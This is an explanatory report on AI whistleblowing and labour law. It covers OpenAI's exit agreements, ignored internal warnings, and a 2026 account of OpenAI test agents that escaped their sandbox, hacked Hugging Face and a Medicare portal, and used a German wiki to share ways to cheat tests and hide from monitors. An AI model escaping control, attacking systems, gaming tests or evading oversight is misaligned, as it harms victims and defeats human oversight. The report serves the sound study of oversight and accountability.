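Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024) reports that one signatory, William Saunders, said the exit agreements and the firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner led to the requests. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him after he sent the board a memo about poor security, and that the company's official reason was that he had leaked information. He says he too refused to sign the exit agreement, giving up close to $1 million.

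The letter asked AI companies to:

1. Stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop using vested pay to punish such criticism.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. Let staff raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Refrain from punishing people who publicly reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

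OpenAI had already promised much of the first request. The fourth request was the most contentious. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process where one existed, but said employees should otherwise be free to go to the public. A company without such a process would therefore have had to tolerate public disclosures immediately, until it created one. The letter left open who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed.

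### The case for confidentiality

AI labs have good reasons to keep some things secret. A competitor could copy an expensive method from one careless interview. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could run it without the company's safeguards. People who worry about AI risk have reason to want these secrets protected, and Aschenbrenner had urged OpenAI in a memo to guard them better against foreign spies.

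Secrecy may also help colleagues speak frankly. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, objected that the fourth request would let safety staff reveal whatever they thought necessary. He argued that lab leaders had let employees voice worries about AI in public on the understanding that they would not share confidential information, and that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might expose a launch afterwards. Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is encouraging, but it concerns objections raised inside the company, and colleagues might be much warier of someone who had gone to a newspaper.

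None of this justifies a lifelong ban on criticism. A former employee who uses only public information to call a product launch reckless reveals no secrets to competitors or thieves. An employer may still want protection from former employees with a grudge. Some companies offer extra severance pay in return for a promise not to criticize them, but OpenAI offered departing employees only the equity they had already earned.

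Confidentiality agreements probably silence more people than non-disparagement agreements do. Barnes listed them first among the deterrents to safety criticism, since they cover almost anything an employee has observed at work. Barnes listed the informal power of labs second, because they can collaborate less with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts third.

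Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories made few specific allegations. Kokotajlo gave one main example in The New York Times, that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this when the article appeared. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain the apparent lack of specifics. Outsiders could not tell whether that was the reason, or whether the signatories offered few specifics because they were mostly worried about where the company was heading, which is difficult to document.

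### A danger that broke no law

The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Protecting employees who report on a reasonable belief does not solve this problem, because the conduct they believe is happening must usually still be a violation.

For example, Grassley (2024), a letter that the Republican senator Chuck Grassley sent to Altman that summer, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of a new model, GPT-4o, to meet a launch date in May. Even if the report was true, no American law required the tests, so an employee who reported the rushed testing might have been describing a broken promise and a serious danger without describing a crime.

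OpenAI said staff could use an anonymous integrity hotline, among other routes. These may have been enough for concerns that managers wanted to hear about, but they did little for employees who objected to the managers' own plans. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who represented the group without charge, argued that employees needed to be able to discuss such risks freely.

The exit agreements were easier to challenge than the risks, because the contracts themselves may have been illegal. American securities rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report possible violations to the SEC. One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with it, and their lawyers described the case in a letter of 1 July. According to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), they alleged that OpenAI's agreements:

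- made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities;
- kept secret agreements that themselves broke the rules;
- made employees give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The lawyers asked for fines even if OpenAI had since corrected the contracts. The SEC told Business Insider that it does not comment on whether a complaint exists, and there is no public sign that it has acted on this one. Grassley gave OpenAI until 15 August to say whether it had removed the restrictive terms and how many employees had asked permission to speak to federal authorities.

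### Contracts since 2024

OpenAI seems to have kept its promise about equity. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he still held OpenAI equity at the time. This is only one case, so the evidence is weak. Under the old exit agreements, though, he would have had to wonder whether such a statement put that equity at risk.

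Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity because he left after four months and it vested after six. Most companies with vesting schedules would have treated him the same way. He lost pay he had not yet earned, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take pay that Kokotajlo already had. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which makes his warning somewhat more credible.

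Confidentiality agreements still strongly restrain employees from speaking out, although California now protects some who report catastrophic risks. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes how Google DeepMind employees in London are increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they can say. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that researchers there want to get out of these agreements so they can discuss the dangers in public. Only two of the thirteen signatories of the 2024 call for a right to warn came from DeepMind.

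Contracts can restrict outside experts too. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what the people who test their models may publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. A company can reasonably ask to remove technical secrets before publication. If it can also remove embarrassing results, an evaluator who finds a danger may be no freer to describe it than an employee.

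## The warnings raised inside AI labs in 2026

Confidentiality agreements limited what OpenAI's employees could tell outsiders, but employees could still warn executives. Two employees did so by email, months before the company's models broke out of their tests and attacked other organisations. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes the exchange, based on messages the newspaper saw. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing what they could do. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

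The executives clearly heard the warning, since they answered it, but there is less evidence about what they did next. The two anonymous employees said OpenAI added no new security measures, according to the fuller text in Business Standard (2026). OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to a summary of the article in The Straits Times. But some outside security researchers said the company at first disregarded them when they reported flaws that let them read employees' internal messages.

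Hindsight may make the emails look more prophetic than they were. Employees at a company in a hurry probably send many messages about weak monitoring, and journalists look for the ones that came before a disaster. The executives may also have thought the risk was real but small. Still, better monitoring would have been worth having even if no model had escaped.

### Signals during the tests

OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that can work on their own for long periods. Some of the tests measured how well agents could find and exploit security flaws, so the agents were supposed to stay inside a closed environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's 26 August technical report on what went wrong.

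In May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents of unknown origin had attacked it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI confirmed five days later that the agents were its own.

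The two employees had asked for better monitoring, but the alert of 27 June suggests that monitoring alone would not have been enough, because the tool worked and people looked at what it had found. They may have lacked a rule for when to stop a test, or not known what the other team had seen a month earlier. OpenAI concedes in its report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

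Familiarity may have made the signals less alarming. Blumenthal (2026), a letter to Sam Altman from the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Someone who has seen agents misbehave in ten tests without serious harm will find it easier to let the eleventh continue. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

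### Why Australia heard twelve weeks late

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November at a senator's request. The agent retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

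The breach happened on 18 June, California time, and OpenAI did not notify Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, 84 days later. The company seems not to have known about the breach for up to 55 of those days. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, while reviewing billions of earlier agent runs, and OpenAI then took another 29 days to notify the agency.

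OpenAI has explained this second delay by saying it had meant to give the affected agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company has some reason to check its facts before it tells a government about a break-in. But the flaw was still there in mid-September, when Services Australia confirmed it, and someone else could have used it in the meantime. A two-line warning in August would have let the agency start repairs while OpenAI kept investigating.

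OpenAI also sent the email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. The Australian government was therefore responsible for part of the delay. But OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had broken into a government system, and it could have telephoned someone senior. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then.

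After the Hugging Face attack, the Democratic US representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan also wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. On 2 September, Casar complained that the company was unwilling to provide the information they requested. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach three weeks earlier.

No OpenAI employee is known to have objected to the delay or contacted Australia separately. An engineer who knew about the breach in August could reasonably have assumed that the company was preparing to report it, much as Stephen Quake assumed that a hospital committee was supervising He Jiankui. That assumption would have been correct, but the company still reported the breach a month late.

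ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken too long. On 29 September the company apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). OpenAI also agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

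### The German wiki

Some of the people inside OpenAI who were investigating the Hugging Face attack wanted to look for a wider pattern. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, 4 September) reported that they met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers. Four people familiar with the matter described the resistance. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation of the incident.

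For about two months from May, OpenAI agents had also used DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, in which they shared ways to cheat on their tests and hide from human monitors. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks but kept quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face.

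Other people at OpenAI may have known much earlier. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a report by Nightingale, the outside researchers who discovered the edits. They found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. According to Blumenthal's letter, the researchers think the company was aware by June. Both dates may be right if a few engineers stopped the agents in June and senior officials heard about it only in August.

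Nolan, summarizing the Reuters report, writes that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. The article of 4 September describes resistance to a wider investigation and the company's decision not to disclose, but no such pressure on individuals.

OpenAI confirmed its role after the story came out. It said the wiki incident was a case of misalignment, in which an AI system does not do what people intended, and that it resembled cases OpenAI had already disclosed. It also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases and promised to publish one. That argument is partly fair. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the European code of practice OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents does not clearly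 count as either. But a company doesn't need a standard to answer a direct question from Congress. OpenAI did send the European Commission a report about the wiki, though the Commission would not say when it arrived.

The agents had left their messages on a public website, so outsiders could find them without an employee's help. He Jiankui's trial came to light in a similar way, through an entry in a public registry. The employees who spoke to Reuters disclosed how long OpenAI had known, which the website could not show.

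### Three dismissals

Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine some of its records of the attack, and Korbak was their technical contact there.

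The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni says the company told him in the exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job.

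Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access afterwards.

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a company statement that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told NPR that each had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

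On 8 October the three published a letter denying misconduct. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) lists the letter's recipients as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. The three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models do. They also warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak as freely as before. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the recommendations.

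The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. Both sides agree that OpenAI gave the handling of information as its reason for the firings, but the company has not said what information was involved or published any findings. According to the letter, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. So he did share some materials, and the dispute in his case may be about whether he removed enough. In Wang's case, it matters what she opened and when, but OpenAI has not made either public.

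The timing is somewhat suspicious. Blumenthal's letter, sent about three weeks before the dismissals, cites a post by Korbak as its source for OpenAI's embarrassing acknowledgment that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. But people who work closely with outside evaluators have more chances than most to break a rule about sensitive information, so an honest investigation might well have implicated some of the same people.

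The Karolinska doctors faced a similar accusation over patients' records. Rules about information are necessary, but almost anyone who gathers evidence of a danger, or explains it to an outsider, risks breaking one. If only the employer decides whether someone broke a rule, the rest of the staff cannot tell a fair dismissal from a reprisal. OpenAI could at least give each of the three a written account of what they did wrong, which would reveal no secrets to anyone new. Balesni has invited OpenAI to do so but doubts that it will.

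The dismissals could make people more cautious even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Employees have seen the main contact for an outside investigation lose his job over how he spoke to the investigators, and he says nobody told him which conversation was the problem. A colleague who takes over that work will probably say less. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. By early December, there was no sign that any of the three had sued.

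### A thousand signatures and one resignation

Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that in February, several other employees left AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, or warned publicly about the dangers of their technology. One, an Anthropic researcher, left partly to write poetry.

A week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a joint letter. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Wang had coined the term "pacing", according to the letter she later wrote with Balesni and Korbak.

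Only thirteen people signed the call for a right to warn in 2024, and six of them withheld their names. A company can hardly punish a thousand people at once, particularly when its chief scientist is among them. But a statement that so many people can sign is bound to be general, and the joint letter called for a policy without identifying which test to stop.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to NPR, the attack on Hugging Face contributed to his decision.

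The post spread far beyond the AI industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the resignation as especially striking because Anthropic has made responsible development a core part of its identity. Coxon was giving his opinion of two companies he had seen from the inside, and he did not need to reveal anything confidential to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo had believed he was giving up a fortune to be able to do the same.

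The heads of both companies soon moved in the direction Coxon wanted. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He promised outside evaluators a place inside the company, and Altman made the same promise that day. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

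Coxon probably deserves only a little of the credit. Amodei may well have been writing the essay before the resignation, and the companies were already under pressure from the attack, the joint letter, the Reuters story and Congress. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also slowed the release of an earlier Astra model in August because of possible critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI's September pause came as further breaches were emerging, including breaches of American government websites. Coxon did, however, bring the subject to people who had not been following it.

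Governments were harder to persuade. President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", and Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two safety bills through Congress. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that commits participating companies to internal controls and independent auditors. Companies that agree to slow down also face legal risk. Four subscribers to AI services have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that a coordinated slowdown breaks competition law.

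### Two dozen anonymous sources

By November the disagreement had moved to unreleased models. On 24 November Axios published "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release", based on more than two dozen sources and summarised in *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026). The sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or perhaps impossible to control in tests. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many current safety methods.

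The people who raised warnings disagreed about what to do. Some wanted training to stop, while others thought the companies could bring the models under control. Many complained that executives put profit first and were out of touch with the dangers. Being out of touch seems an odd charge against Amodei, who writes at length about the risk to humanity. They may have meant that leaders who understand the danger carry on anyway.

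In replies printed by Axios, OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Anthropic's point about internal models is strong, because the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI had never released. Employees who only want to stop a dangerous model from reaching customers may leave most of the risk in place.

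Readers cannot tell how senior these anonymous sources are or whether they have worked with the models in question, and two dozen is a small part of the staff of two large companies. But so many people at competing firms would have difficulty inventing the same story. The sources also gained no fame from speaking, and they risked their jobs. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had fired three employees over their handling of information.

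### How far each warning got

A warning can fail because nobody gives it, because the right person never hears it, because that person doesn't believe it, or because they believe it but do nothing. The table shows whether each of the main warnings, once given, reached the right person, was believed, and led to action.

| Warning | Who heard it | Did they accept it? | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
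| Two employees' emails about monitoring | OpenAI executives | Unclear; they answered that the tests had to keep to schedule | No new safeguards, by the employees' account |
| The alert of 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Partly; they traced the activity but saw no need to stop the test | Agents attacked Hugging Face in July |
| Investigators' wish to look beyond Hugging Face | Others at OpenAI, including legal advisers | Disputed | Outside researchers found the German wiki |
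| The joint letter of July | The public and the American government | Senior scientists at the labs signed it; the president later called such warnings a hoax | Two labs promised in September to slow down |
| Coxon's resignation | The public and legislators | Amodei and Altman agreed that the industry should slow down | The same promises, within days |
| The three researchers' letter | OpenAI's safety bodies and the public | OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations | No sign that OpenAI has reconsidered the dismissals |
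| The sources who spoke to Axios | The public | Both companies accepted that safety might delay releases | Too early to judge |

Someone spoke up in each of these cases, so silence cannot be the main explanation for what went wrong at OpenAI. The two employees did what most advice to worried staff recommends, raising a specific concern early and in writing with people who had the power to act on it. Perhaps others who knew as much said nothing, and their warnings would have helped.

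In their emails, the two employees asked executives to risk a delay to protect against something that had not happened yet. Those executives were also responsible for the release date, a milder version of the conflict of interest at the Karolinska Institute. More emails to them would probably not have changed the answer, but someone who did not have to meet the release date might have weighed the concern differently. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that could do this. Blumenthal asked the company when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations. There is no public sign that the two employees' concern ever reached the committee.

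The attack on Hugging Face changed the companies' behavior more than any of the warnings did. Fortune (2026) and Axios report that OpenAI paused some of its work afterwards, and Anthropic paused some of its tests too. Executives needed much less persuading when the later warnings reached them, because they had just seen a model do real damage. Nobody can rely on an attack like this to make companies act in time. The agents at Hugging Face took some code and credentials, but a more capable model might do harm that leaves no chance to respond to the next warning.

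General warnings may also have achieved most of what they can inside the labs. Pachocki and Kaplan have signed a letter about the danger, and Amodei has written an essay about it. Leaders at these companies know that their colleagues and competitors are worried, so pluralistic ignorance no longer explains much at the top. A man quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Such leaders would learn little from another resignation. They are less likely to know that a particular test is poorly monitored, or that on-call staff have decided to let it run, and employees who do know can still change a decision that day by telling them.

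## What the laws protect an AI worker for reporting

An employee who tells a manager to stop a test may be contradicting the person who can fire them. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that American federal law does not protect whistleblowers in private companies by default. Congress has passed laws to protect them in particular industries, such as railways and food processing, but not in AI. AI workers therefore depend mostly on state law, especially in California, where most leading American labs have their headquarters.

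### California's law on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 has protected some AI workers since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using 10^26 or more computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

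The law's special protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team clearly qualifies, but an engineer who builds products may not. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but amendments removed them, according to a California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025.

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition. There must be a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

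- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out some serious dangers. LawAI imagines a lab whose tests show that a model can give terrorists excellent guidance on conventional explosives. LawAI was writing about an earlier draft, but the final list does not include conventional explosives either.

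Harm to children from a chatbot would also be hard to fit into the definition. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

Covered employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself, which may be the more useful option. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and Kodama and Chen note that breaking the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If a lab has promised to monitor agents during dangerous tests and is not doing so, an employee can report that without having to argue that 50 people might die.

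The whistleblower section of California's SB 53, which FindLaw reproduces, protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists, outside evaluators, or the organisation that a model might attack, so it would not have protected an OpenAI employee who telephoned Hugging Face with a warning. It also omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the labs' own reports of critical safety incidents.

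The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a danger or a violation. If the developer retaliates, the employee can sue and has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the report. A court can temporarily block the punishment while the case continues, and it must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence.

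Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except any who are accused in them. The monthly updates should help people who expect nobody to read their report. But quarterly sharing is too slow for a test that is already running. If someone had reported OpenAI's alert of 27 June this way, the directors might not have learned of it until September, long after the attack on Hugging Face.

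An employee can use the anonymous channel with a good-faith (honest) belief, but protection from retaliation also requires reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry can therefore send a report and still be vulnerable if the company works out who wrote it.

### Broader laws in California and New York

An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in any job. According to FindLaw, it protects people who report to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a violation of a law or regulation. The law protects a report even if making it is part of the person's job. This matters for safety testers, because their employers might otherwise argue that a tester's report was ordinary work and therefore not protected.

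Section 1102.5 protects reports of legal violations, including violations of SB 53, so a product engineer who cannot use SB 53's special protections can still report a violation under it. It does not protect reports of a danger that breaks no law, or stop an employer from acting against someone who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets.

On top of other remedies, an employer that retaliates can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a large AI lab. Another California law, SB 497, may help the employee more. It creates a presumption that punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation, though the employer can try to prove otherwise.

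New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects employees who report a danger even if the conduct causing it is legal. They must reasonably believe that their employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't specify how the harm must happen. It also covers former employees and individual contractors. Anyone covered can report to a supervisor or a public body, but must try to tell a supervisor first unless the danger is imminent and serious or another exception applies. A court can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages.

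State laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, but New York and Illinois also protect reports of public danger. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the only exception, but LawAI points out the Illinois protection. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend New York's approach as a model for AI. That approach would help many more AI workers if California adopted it.

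New York's RAISE Act, a safety law similar to California's SB 53, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days for most incidents. Once the act is in force, an employee in New York who discovers that a lab has missed the deadline will be able to report that the lab broke the law, as well as reporting a danger.

### European protection and the AI Office's tool

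The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learned about through their work. It covers contractors, former staff and people who work for a company's subcontractors or suppliers. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they can report violations that have happened or are very likely to happen. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason.

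Ganz and Koch note that the Directive requires whoever receives a report to acknowledge it within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. The Directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when danger is imminent. The American laws described here have no such provision.

Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that from August the Directive would protect people who report violations of the EU's AI Act. It applies to employees whose contracts are under EU law, so it would not help most people in San Francisco. The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, already had an online reporting tool in January, but the Directive did not protect people who used it to report AI Act violations before August.

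The EU's code of practice covers some of the gap. Companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, agreed not to retaliate against anyone who tells the authorities about systemic risks they learned of through work for the company. The person needs reasonable grounds for the claim but does not have to identify a violation. This sounds broad enough to include contractors and possibly staff outside Europe. But the companies made the promise to regulators, so a worker may have no way to enforce it in court.

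The Directive may also not cover warnings about unreleased models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A lab could therefore argue that a reckless test of an unreleased research model, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, did not violate the Act. Regulators might answer that the duty to manage risks begins before release.

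### The federal bills

The most developed federal proposal is U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S.1792, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report three kinds of problem:

- violations of federal law in connection with AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
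- security lapses that could let someone steal the most advanced AI systems.

The bill would protect workers who report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or people inside the company with the power to act, as long as they reasonably believe what they report. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get their job back, twice the pay they had lost, and compensation for other harm. No contract could take away these rights or force the worker into private arbitration.

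Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* records a companion bill in the House the same day. The Senate sent its bill to a committee, and a year later BillTrack50 still listed this as the last action.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes in some form. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version of the bill in July over the war in Iran. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 a week later, but that vote did not decide the outcome of the amendment, which was offered in the Senate.

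Sayidali and colleagues think the whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, are weaker than Grassley's. A separate House draft would create a programme for reporting AI incidents at the Defense Department. According to Mondaq, it is meant to include protected disclosures by service members, civilian staff and federal contractors.

By early December there was no sign that any of these proposals had become law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. An employee deciding this month whether to speak cannot count on the proposed federal protections.

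### One warning under each law

Suppose an employee has seen logs showing that AI agents reached the internet without permission during a test of their hacking skills. The test is still running, and nobody outside the lab has been harmed. She thinks the agents could break into other organisations' systems, and she wants to tell her manager and, if he does nothing, the government. Sayidali and colleagues discuss a similar case and conclude that it is unclear whether current law would protect her.

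In California, an AI worker's legal protection depends first on her job. If she works on safety incidents, SB 53 can protect her, but she needs reasonable cause to think the damage could be catastrophic. A prediction of exactly what happened at Hugging Face, and nothing worse, would have fallen far short of that threshold. But the law covers foreseeable harm even when it isn't the most likely outcome, so she could argue that an agent able to break into one company might also break into a hospital network or a bank. She would be wise to include that argument in her report.

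She should also check whether the lab is following its published framework. If it promised to stop a test when agents escape and hasn't stopped, she can report a violation that is already happening. This would help her even more if she worked on products and had to rely on section 1102.5, which covers information that "discloses a violation". A future break-in might be a crime, but it is uncertain whether a court would apply that wording to a crime nobody has committed yet.

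In New York she would only need to reasonably believe that there is a substantial and specific danger, and the logs are good evidence of one. The table compares her position with that of three other people who have the same worry, assuming each works where the law applies.

| Person | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | New York | EU Directive | S.1792, if passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee | Yes, if her job covers safety incidents and she reasonably fears a catastrophe or sees a violation of SB 53 | Only for a violation of law | Yes | Yes, if the test probably violates the AI Act; uncertain for an unreleased model | Yes, if she reasonably believes the lab is not responding appropriately |
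| Contractor | No | Agency workers may qualify, for a violation of law; independent contractors do not | Yes, for individual contractors | Same as the employee | Same as the employee |
| Employee of an outside evaluator | No | Against her own employer only, for a violation of law | Probably not | Probably the same as the employee | Against her own employer only |
| Researcher at another company who heard from a friend | No | Against her own employer only, and a rumour may be too weak | No | Probably not | Against her own employer only, and a rumour may be too weak |

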